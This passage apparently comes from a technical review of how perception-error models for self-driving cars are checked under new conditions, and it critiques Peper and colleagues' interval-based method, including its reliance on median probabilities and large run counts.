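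All such evidence depends on the conditions in which it was collected, and a change of season or a new camera could invalidate any of these surrogates. Peper and colleagues have the most developed method for checking a model in new conditions. They collect new data, work out which error rates are now plausible in each tile, and calculate the probability that these rates fall inside the old intervals. In the waypoint example, this probability was between 65% and 78% when nothing had changed. It fell to zero when a constant bias in the estimates cut the success rate from 100% to about 50% or less. They did not test smaller biases because they could not tell whether those invalidated the model, so the results do not show how well the method detects a gradual change.

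The probabilities they report are also medians over all the tiles. With a median of 78%, the model could be badly wrong in almost half of them, possibly the ones where the car is closest to the edge of the road. The lowest probability would be a safer basis for a guarantee, but Peper and colleagues found it too sensitive to tiles with little data. The check also used 1,000 runs in each new environment. A manufacturer could collect that many before launching in a new city, but a car that drives into unfamiliar fog has only the frames it has just recorded.
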